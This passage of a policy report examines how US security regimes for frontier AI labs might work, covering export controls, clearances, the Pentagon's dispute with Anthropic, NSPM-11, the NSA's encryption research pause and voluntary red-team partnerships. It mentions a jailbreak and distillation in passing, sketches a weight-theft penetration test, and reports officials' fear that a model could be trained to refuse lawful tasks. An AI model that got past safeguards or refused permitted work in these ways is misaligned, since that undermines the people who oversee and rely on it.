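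Few customers can switch easily. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall there was no ready alternative. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organizations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home markets, but 43% said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty. RUSI expects restrictions to push developing countries toward open models, many of them Chinese. Two weeks was too short to tell how many customers would switch.

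### Defense-style controls on a mass-market product

A contractor that sells radar knows each buyer and can apply for a license before shipping. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to what it called hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had never given the company proof of their nationality. Sorting these users by nationality would be hard. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100 million users in the United States, five million of them foreign persons, and that its nationality check is right 99% of the time. The service would admit 50,000 people who needed a license and block 950,000 who didn't.

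With more warning, Anthropic could have verified its customers, as banks do for millions of people, and restored Fable 5 first to those who proved they were Americans. Blocking foreign countries would be simpler than verifying customers, but blocked users can go through an intermediary, as the Chinese distillers did. The June 26 list worked because it covered about 100 known institutions. Defense-style licensing therefore looks feasible for a powerful model with a few vetted customers, but very disruptive for a consumer product.

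The episode is weak evidence about security regimes in general, because the government acted overnight on a contested claim about misuse, and nobody had stolen anything. A rule requiring labs to guard their weights could leave every customer's access unchanged. The controls produced a stronger filter and gave officials earlier access to future models, so the return of Fable 5 doesn't show that they were pointless. The two sides dispute whether Anthropic had refused a less drastic request, so it is unclear whether such a request would have achieved as much.

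### Keeping the sensitive work at home

A government that wanted lasting controls would have to decide where labs may keep their secrets. The simplest answer is to keep the best models' weights and the most sensitive research in the United States and let foreigners use the models remotely. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and return, a delay that hardly matters when a model takes several seconds to answer. Labs would also have fewer sites to defend.

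But some customers need their data to stay in their own country, and the lab could serve them locally only with a model it was willing to expose. The policy would be drastic for Google DeepMind. Its London researchers would have to move or stop working on the best models, and they would still remember the methods they had learned. Britain might also object, since sending weights from London to California is an export from Britain.

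The Commerce Department already treats some foreign sites differently depending on who owns them. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, companies need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that qualifying users with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A similar exemption for weights could let an American lab keep them in its own building in Singapore but not in a local company's. But weights would need tighter protection than chips, because a thief who copies them once can then make unlimited copies.

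The same rule requires a license for chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Because the condition applies to the hardware, officials can control remote use without arguing that each remote session is an export. This approach has a firmer legal basis than the June letter, but it helps only where the hardware falls under export controls.

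### Clearing sites in allied countries

Defense companies have long worked across borders under agreements between governments. The United States and its close allies protect each other's classified information and can vouch for companies they have cleared. Since September 2024, the State Department has let approved organizations in Australia, Britain and the United States trade many defense items without individual licenses, though this exemption excludes the most sensitive technology.

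Under such an agreement, British officials could vet Google DeepMind's London staff and inspect the site to a standard that the US government accepted. Each government would promise to report break-ins to the other. The hardest cases would be people from third countries, such as an Indian researcher in London. The ITAR rule on "substantive contacts" offers a model for these cases because it accepts a clearance from the host government in place of the employer's own screening, as Just Security notes.

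This is the best fit for a lab whose researchers already live in an allied country, but it would take time. Existing agreements mostly protect government secrets or listed defense items, and a lab's privately developed weights are usually neither. Allies also disagree about whom to trust, as the reported dispute over the South Korean company shows. An agreement would be more useful to customers if it required the US government to give notice before cutting off an approved site, but it would probably insist on an exception for emergencies.

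### Separate national units

A lab could instead split itself into national companies, each with its own staff, computers and models. The British company would follow British rules, and the American one would not share anything protected by US rules. This would work well enough for sales and for running finished models, but it would be wasteful for research because two teams would have to discover the same methods separately.

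If the units shared weights, the split would also create more targets. If each of three sites had an independent 5% chance of losing the same weights in a year, the chance of at least one losing them would be about 14%. If the units did not share weights, the foreign ones would have to sell weaker models or train their own, at a cost few national markets could cover.

A national unit doesn't fully protect customers either, as long as an American parent controls it. RUSI reports that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend services in Europe. That promise may reassure a customer over several years, but an order like the one of June 12 takes effect within hours.

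### When two governments give conflicting orders

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to request documents about general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

The Commission could demand access to a model while an order like the June one is in force. If the lab lets a French official in Brussels test the model, the lab may be making an unlicensed export, and a willful violation can be punished with prison. Refusing would break European law. The lab could ask Washington for a license, but the Commission's deadline might pass first. It could also withdraw the model from Europe, but its customers there would lose access to it.

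Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Under the president's June 2 executive order, the US government may see certain models before release, and the threshold for selecting them is classified. A participating lab might learn things about its own model that it could not include in documents the Commission requests. RUSI contrasts the US arrangement with the EU's powers, which rest on published law, and adds that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

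Governments could prevent most of these conflicts in advance. Washington could issue a standing license for named European evaluators, who would query the model remotely or in a guarded room without access to the weights. The 2007 agreement under which the EU and the United States protect each other's classified information could cover sensitive findings. European law lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. If it chose American citizens, testing the model would not be an export. Their report to Brussels might be, however, if it described how to build something that export law controls.

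## What power a security regime gives the government over the companies

The June 2026 export order against Anthropic showed how much the government can do to a lab with a single letter. A defense-style regime would give officials more powers of this kind, which they could use for purposes that have little to do with stopping spies. For example, they could press a lab to drop its limits on military use, and a lab that needs the government's approval to operate may find it hard to refuse this or other demands.

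### What a lab could refuse, and at what price

Clearances let officials decide who works on a model. Today, a lab that loses its facility clearance loses little besides its classified contracts. If Congress made clearances a condition of working on frontier models, withdrawing them would stop the lab's research. An employee who is denied a clearance can usually ask for a hearing, but courts have rarely questioned officials' judgment of the risk since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). If the denial stood, the company would have to move the person to other work or give up frontier development.

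The government can also cancel its contracts, usually at any time, if it pays for the work already done. A lab with mostly private customers can survive that, but losing computing power would be worse. If the government owned the most secure data centers, as Nevo proposes, and the law required the strongest models to run there, officials could give a cooperative lab more computing time than one that resisted them. The lab that resisted could move its models back to its own facilities only if the law allowed it.

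Inspectors on site would see a lab's business plans and internal disputes as well as its locks and access logs. A defense contractor that refuses to let them in risks losing its clearance. A lab without a clearance could normally insist on a warrant, but courts make an exception for closely regulated industries such as gun dealing, and a strict security law might put AI in that group.

The president's June 2 executive order lets labs choose whether to give the government early access to their models. But officials who want that access can also block a model's sale to foreigners, and Anthropic promised them more early access as the June export controls ended.

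Rules on publication are the easiest to fight in court, because the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to ban speech in advance. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but he relied on the Atomic Energy Act, and no similar law covers AI. Employees with security clearances have much less freedom to publish, because they sign secrecy agreements.

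### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials have already used a security power in a dispute over how the military may use a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon saw no security risk in those terms at the time. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

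That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later noted that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

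Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The government then did much more than end a contract:

- On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.
- About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defense.
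- On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

Under Secretary Emil Michael made the written case for the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, a day after the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, the NSA was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that the court cites.

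### Two courts, two answers

As Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, the two designations rest on different laws. The company challenged them in different courts, which disagreed.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defense procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
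| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and gave it no hearing first | The law covers what a supplier does, whatever its motive |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage a deployed model. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't see, change or shut down that copy, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her conclusion that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

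A federal court ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defense work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considers necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Testing doesn't fully remove that fear, because a supplier can train its own limits into the next model before delivering it.

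The judges in Washington disagreed about the wording of the 2018 act, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but its worry about the precedent follows directly from the majority's reading. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when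 Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The government's supporters have a serious argument about reliability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the government to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a defense contractor should be unable to use Claude for its payroll.

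The litigation was still under way in late November. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to revisit its decision, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings for the executive branch three times since 2018.

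The dispute is strong evidence that officials may use security powers to win an argument that isn't about security. Anthropic still kept its two restrictions and went on selling Claude to the public, because most of its business didn't need the Pentagon's permission. Under a regime that required clearances for all frontier research, the same officials could have threatened the whole company.

### The terms NSPM-11 set for vendors

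Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, while both cases were pending. It turns part of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. Those agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The memo also directs the heads of these agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The directive also covers those companies' work as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

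A ban on remote off switches makes sense, since soldiers can't depend on a tool its maker can turn off during a battle. Anthropic could not turn off a deployed copy of Claude, and its two restrictions were only promises in a contract. The memo's wording doesn't settle whether such a promise counts as an ability to "prevent use". Breaking Defense reads the memo as ending contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, but notes that its exceptions could let the NSA keep using Mythos.

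A lab that dislikes these terms can stop selling to national security agencies, and the memo doesn't threaten its sales to other customers. But a lab that accepts them has little recourse if the government breaks its own commitments. The memo forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech, but it creates no rights enforceable in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

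Two former officials objected less to the memo's text than to what it leaves open. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, asks who should decide which uses are off limits: the lab, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to respect the checks on its power (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

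### The pause on encryption research

Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages by scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. By the fall of 2026, AI was finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Axios reported that the labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. On December 2, the NSA and American technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than experts had believed.

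Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story of December 6, cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, Google's nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI's pause became public on November 30.

The same two people described rules the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and labs would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not find out whether these would be legal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Officials often require clearances for government work but have rarely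 used them to restrict theoretical science. Doing so here would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many strong encryption programs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide who sees what and when. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they were restricting their customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used encryption. Caution serves the public here, because criminals could exploit a published flaw before banks and software companies replace the broken method.

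Critics doubt the restrictions would work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts also argue that controls on research would hurt national security.

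One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If Chinese labs kept working on encryption during the pause, and the general estimate also applies to that field, the United States lost almost two-thirds of its lead there.

The proposed clearances would also affect foreign researchers. Some non-American cryptographers fear that the government will classify their own work and then forbid them to see it. Labs would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or give the research to American staff.

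The NSA answered on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It said it was helping the labs defend themselves against foreign intelligence services so that they could develop their technology at full speed. But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Its statement is therefore consistent with a halt in one field while the rest of AI research continues.

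If Reuters' sources are right, the NSA stopped a line of research at three leading labs without a public order. Outsiders don't know what would have happened to a lab that refused. They can't tell whether the companies agreed because they thought the danger was serious, because they didn't want to offend an agency that also tests models and helps protect them from spies, or for both reasons.

The first-look proposal raises a further problem, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it learns of a flaw before anyone else, it can warn the companies that use the broken method, or keep quiet and read other countries' messages. If it keeps quiet, American banks stay exposed to any foreign lab that finds the same flaw.

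### A state with the only strong models

If a security regime kept the best American models from every foreign spy, and officials also kept them from the public, the government would have abilities that its citizens could not match or even find out about. Some people consider that a danger in itself, even if the officials who set up the regime are honest.

The argument starts from the fact that governments need people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, leak or stall. If an agency records 100 million phone calls a day and one analyst can check 200 of them, the agency would need 500,000 analysts to check them all. It therefore has to choose its targets, whatever the law allows. A model could check every call, and no analyst would be there to object. A government with the only strong models could also outmatch the journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians who are supposed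 to hold it to account.

Amodei made a related argument in a January 2026 essay, calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company he runs was then resisting the Pentagon's demands, so he had an interest in the argument, but Harris and Harris raised a similar concern while calling for much stricter security.

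Security rules could make such a concentration of power easier to hide. Need-to-know rules reduce the number of people who understand what a model can do, and secrecy agreements can make it a crime to warn the press. But a lab can guard its model well and still sell access to everyone, so security alone does not give the government sole access. For that, the government would need a further power, such as the one in Arnold's proposal to make dangerous models state secrets. The argument is therefore much stronger against secrecy rules and limits on release than against better protection for the weights.

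Defenders of government control reply that somebody has to hold this power, and that elected leaders have a better claim to it than company executives because voters can remove a president but not the head of a private lab. Hegseth used this argument in February when he said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. It is a good reason to stop a company from overruling commanders during an operation, but a weaker one for punishing a company that declines to sell, since the military can still buy elsewhere. Elections also can't correct abuses that voters never hear about. Congress is elected too, which is why Nguyen wants it, and not the executive branch alone, to set the limits.

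A security regime that put vetting, computing power and permission to release models in the same hands would weaken the labs' bargaining position with the government. Another reply is that a security regime would add little, because the labs already depend on the government for visas, export decisions and permits. But the government also depends on the labs. Nguyen observes that national security agencies rely on AI infrastructure they don't own and models they can't reproduce. That probably explains why officials kept discussing Mythos with a company they had just called a threat.

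A lab without protection isn't independent either. Foreign spies, who answer to no American court, could copy or sabotage its models from inside. Someone who fears concentrated power should worry about an authoritarian government with stolen models at least as much as about the US government. This is the best of the replies, but it justifies only measures that keep spies out. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights works equally well whatever the lab's policy on autonomous weapons.

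### Safeguards that would separate protection from control

Congress could start by writing the purpose of the security powers into the law. It could let officials act only against a risk of theft, sabotage or foreign influence, and forbid them to consider a company's public statements or its terms of use. The definitions would have to be precise. In the Anthropic cases, the statute at issue in California refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. The government won under a different law, which two judges read as covering an open disagreement about a contract.

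The law could also require officials to explain in writing why milder measures would not work, as the 2010 provision already does. The Pentagon's failure to describe any milder measure helped Anthropic in court. Such a rule doesn't stop a determined official, but it gives a judge a written explanation to check.

An appeal protects a company better if it is heard before the penalty takes effect. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 act gives a company 60 days to petition the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic petitioned within a week. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. It ruled in September, after the 180 days for removing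 Claude had run out. A security law could require a hearing before the penalty and a quick decision, with an emergency exception that expires after a few weeks. Judges would need access to the classified evidence, or officials could win by saying that their reasons were secret.

Reports to Congress could cover government pressure that never produces a formal order. The NSA's reported request to the labs, for example, gave a court nothing to review. If agencies had to tell the intelligence committees whenever they asked a lab to stop research or hand over results, elected members of both parties would at least know about it. NSPM-11's exceptions, by contrast, go only to White House advisers. The detail in the reports matters too. Hegseth notified Congress about Anthropic, but his letters didn't say which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

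Restrictions on research could also expire unless officials renewed them. The law could set a deadline for the NSA to warn companies that rely on a broken encryption method. The law might have to allow a few exceptions for flaws found only in foreign military systems, and someone outside the NSA should approve those exceptions.

The agency that protects the labs should preferably not also buy from them. Under NSPM-11, the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies that use AI would also run the security partnerships with the labs. An official who wants better contract terms could then hint that a lab must accept them to get help against Chinese hackers. OpenAI's preferred agency, CAISI, is not a military customer, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June export order. An independent commission would be further from both the buyers and the president. It would still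 need the NSA's intelligence and experts, so the NSA could advise on threats while the commission decided what a lab had to do.

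## Voluntary security partnerships

In a voluntary partnership, the government offers a lab help with security. The lab may refuse, and accepting doesn't legally require it to meet any standard. The Trump administration has chosen this option so far. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it told agencies to help labs protect their technology, and in June 2026 the president gave named agencies a deadline. By early December labs had agreed to let officials test their models, but the public knew very little about what the government was doing to keep spies out of the labs.

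### The offer in NSPM-11

The offer takes up one paragraph of NSPM-11, the national security memo of June 5. In it the White House orders the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, or by October 3. The purpose is to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The partnerships "may include":

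- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker
- help with vetting staff
- joint research on security problems that companies can't solve alone
- better physical security and cybersecurity for data centers
- technical support similar to what defense contractors receive

The word "may" allows the agencies to comply by offering only one of these. The memo provides no new money and gives companies no legally enforceable right to help. It also calls for the agencies to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a lab might hear from all four separately.

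Some of this help would address problems that labs can't easily solve themselves. A government vetting service could warn a lab about a job candidate without revealing the intelligence behind the warning. Joint research could speed up work on SL5 technology that nobody can buy yet. The offer doesn't include the ownership limits, compulsory inspections or penalties for weak security that defense contractors face.

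### Early access under the June 2 order

Three days before the memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order's most specific provisions deal with attacks, and especially with models that are good at hacking.

An executive order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars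 using any of these measures to create a mandatory license.

To protect the lab's secrets while officials have access, the order calls for safeguards covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These safeguards don't require the lab to guard its own copies any better. The order also directs the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse in which companies can voluntarily pool the software flaws that AI finds and decide which to fix first. That could help labs indirectly, since they run much of the same software as everyone else.

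### The confidential framework

The White House finished the detailed rules for early access by its August 1 deadline but didn't publish them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On August 4 officials presented the framework to these three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

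Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the terms. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but it apparently defines neither criterion clearly. Companies submit models that are nearly ready for launch to officials from several parts of the administration for review. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs.

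Under one reported term, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the lab's own staff. If she is right, this would be the framework's closest equivalent to a contractor's need-to-know rule, and it would hinder labs that use their newest models in research. The term might instead refer to government employees, which would make it an ordinary precaution.

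In either case, the review comes late as a protection against theft, because a model that is nearly ready for launch has already spent weeks or months on the lab's servers, where a spy could have copied it.

### What existed by December 2026

| Arrangement | What it covers | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Tests of models before release | Five companies have agreements, and two have fixed flaws after tests |
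| June 2 order | Government access for up to 30 days before release | Framework finished in August; no public confirmation by the end of that month that a company had submitted a model |
| NSPM-11 partnerships | Help against theft and distillation | Due October 3; no lab publicly named as a partner |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Independent audits and internal controls | Six companies signed in September |

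The testing agreements are the most developed of the voluntary partnerships. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May CAISI had renegotiated both and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The September safety commitment came out of a meeting between Trump and the companies' chief executives. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

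Much less is public about the NSPM-11 partnerships. The memo has the NSA work through its AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to the NSA web page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. The page says the center wants to work with industry but names no lab.

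In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that "a lot of conversations" were happening with frontier companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he didn't name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. On December 8 the NSA said it was helping labs defend themselves against foreign intelligence services, so some help has probably begun, but outsiders can't tell which labs receive it or what it involves. A classified annex, required under the memo within 90 days, may contain more detail.

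### A red-team exercise from invitation to repair

The memo doesn't explain how a joint exercise would work, but it would probably resemble an ordinary penetration test. For example, the NSA might offer to test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of a lab's best unreleased model.

The lab can refuse a test without giving a reason. If it accepts, the two sides need a written agreement, because breaking into a company's computers without permission is normally a crime. The agreement lists the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may not use, and what they must do with any customer data they come across. If the lab rents its servers, the cloud company has to agree too. Only a few people at the lab know the test dates, so its security team reacts as it would to a real attack.

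The lab places a decoy file beside the real weights. The testers start with something a spy might have, such as one engineer's password, and try to copy the decoy out without setting off an alarm. They might find ten separate ways to do it.

The lab's security chief gets a report, and the NSA keeps a copy unless the agreement forbids it. If the testers used a classified technique, only people with clearances may read about it, and the engineer who has to fix the flaw may not have a clearance. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider getting clearances for the classified tests under the June 2 order. Other labs with the same weakness don't learn of the findings unless someone shares them, and customers and investors don't see any results.

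The NSA would presumably pay its own testers. The lab would pay for its staff's time and for the repairs. Canceling old passwords costs almost nothing, but adding hardware limits on outgoing data could mean rebuilding part of a data center.

Labs don't have to fix the flaws that testers find. NSPM-11 sets no deadline for fixing them and no penalty for ignoring them, whereas a cleared contractor that left a serious weakness open could lose its clearance. A lab might also think the testers exaggerate the danger, much as Anthropic disagreed with officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

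Leaving some of the routes open can waste much of the effort. If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each of the ten routes, the chance of finding at least one is 89%. Closing five routes lowers that chance only to 67%, and closing nine lowers it to 20%. Meanwhile, the lab and the NSA both hold a written list of ways into the lab, which would be valuable to a spy.

If the lab does nothing, the NSA can repeat its warning, go to the company's board or stop helping. If the lab makes repairs, the testers should try again, since a fix can fail or open a new route in.

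The closest public example is encouraging. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the center and Britain's AI Security Institute found security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies then publicly described specific improvements, though no law required them to. But companies may be more willing to publicize a success than a flaw they didn't fix, and fixing a product is usually easier than rebuilding the network that protects the weights. If a former researcher's account to Gladstone is right, OpenAI hasn't always been responsive to warnings.

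### Results from programs for contractors

The government has offered defense contractors voluntary help for years, so there should be evidence on whether it works. The NSA provides much of its help through the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also houses its AI center. The Washington Times (2024) reported that more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies had joined in about four years and that the center was forming a smaller number of partnerships with AI companies.

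Those numbers are membership counts, so they don't show how many thefts the partnerships prevented. Neither the NSA nor the Defense Department appears to have published a comparison of break-ins at companies that accept its help with those at similar companies that don't.

Such a comparison would be hard to make. Companies that volunteer may already be more careful than the rest, which would make the program look better than it is. Better detection would make it look worse. Suppose a company suffers 20 break-ins a year and notices five. With the NSA's help it suffers 16 and notices 12. Its security has improved, but the number of break-ins it reports has more than doubled.

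Defense contractors provide indirect evidence that offering help isn't enough. They did not consistently meet even the cybersecurity duties in their contracts, so a voluntary program probably won't persuade all of them to do more. But many contractors are small firms with little money for security. The leading AI labs are few and rich, so they may respond better.

### What voluntary help can do well

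The government can start voluntary partnerships without waiting for Congress. CMMC is still not fully in force after seven years, while NSPM-11 gave agencies a four-month deadline. Moving faster will do little for security if agencies meet that deadline by holding meetings rather than helping the labs.

A partnership can also give labs information they couldn't buy. An intelligence agency may know which lab a foreign service is targeting, or that a job applicant has a hidden relationship with that service. The September advisory on distillation shows that agencies can share some of what they know with the whole industry at once. However, agencies may have less of this information to share in the future. ITIF (2025) argues that changed priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have weakened the government's ability to detect Chinese economic espionage.

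Companies may be more open about their security weaknesses with an adviser who offers help than with an inspector who can penalize them.

That openness depends on how officials use the information. The June export order, which by Anthropic's account followed a report of a jailbreak, set a bad precedent because it may make labs hesitate to let officials look for more flaws.

The NSA also has its own interests. It uses AI in its work as well as testing it, and Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models." NSPM-11's terms for vendors and the reported pause on encryption research give labs more reason to wonder what an agency will ask for in return.

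Running security partnerships through a civilian agency may not keep them free of political influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's center, now called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. If a political office can see test results, labs may be less willing to share bad ones.

### Where it can fail

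Voluntary help is most useful to a lab that wants better security but doesn't know how to get it, and much less useful to one that knows what to do but won't pay for it. Because voluntary partnerships set no minimum standard, a lab at SL3 could accept every intelligence briefing, decline to install hardware limits on outgoing data, and remain at SL3.

Voluntary partnerships can provide most of their benefit even if one lab refuses help. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and government help cuts that to 3%. The chance of at least one theft is 41% if no lab accepts help, 14% if all do, and 20% if one refuses. But a state that needs only one model could concentrate on the lab that refused, and that lab may have refused because its security was poor.

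The largest American labs have so far joined at least some of the arrangements, but smaller labs have less say in them. Nolan reports that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models. The makers of these models fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Labs may also feel they can't really refuse. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out of the June 2 framework may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" out of public view. If he is right, labs would face regulatory pressure without the usual published rules and appeals.

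Secrecy also makes the program hard to judge. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. A columnist at Semafor agrees that secret tests don't inspire confidence, but thinks the government probably has little to hide yet because the field is so new. If so, the government may not yet know how to test these models well.

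Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But officials could reveal how many labs take part and how many flaws they have fixed without showing spies how to break in.

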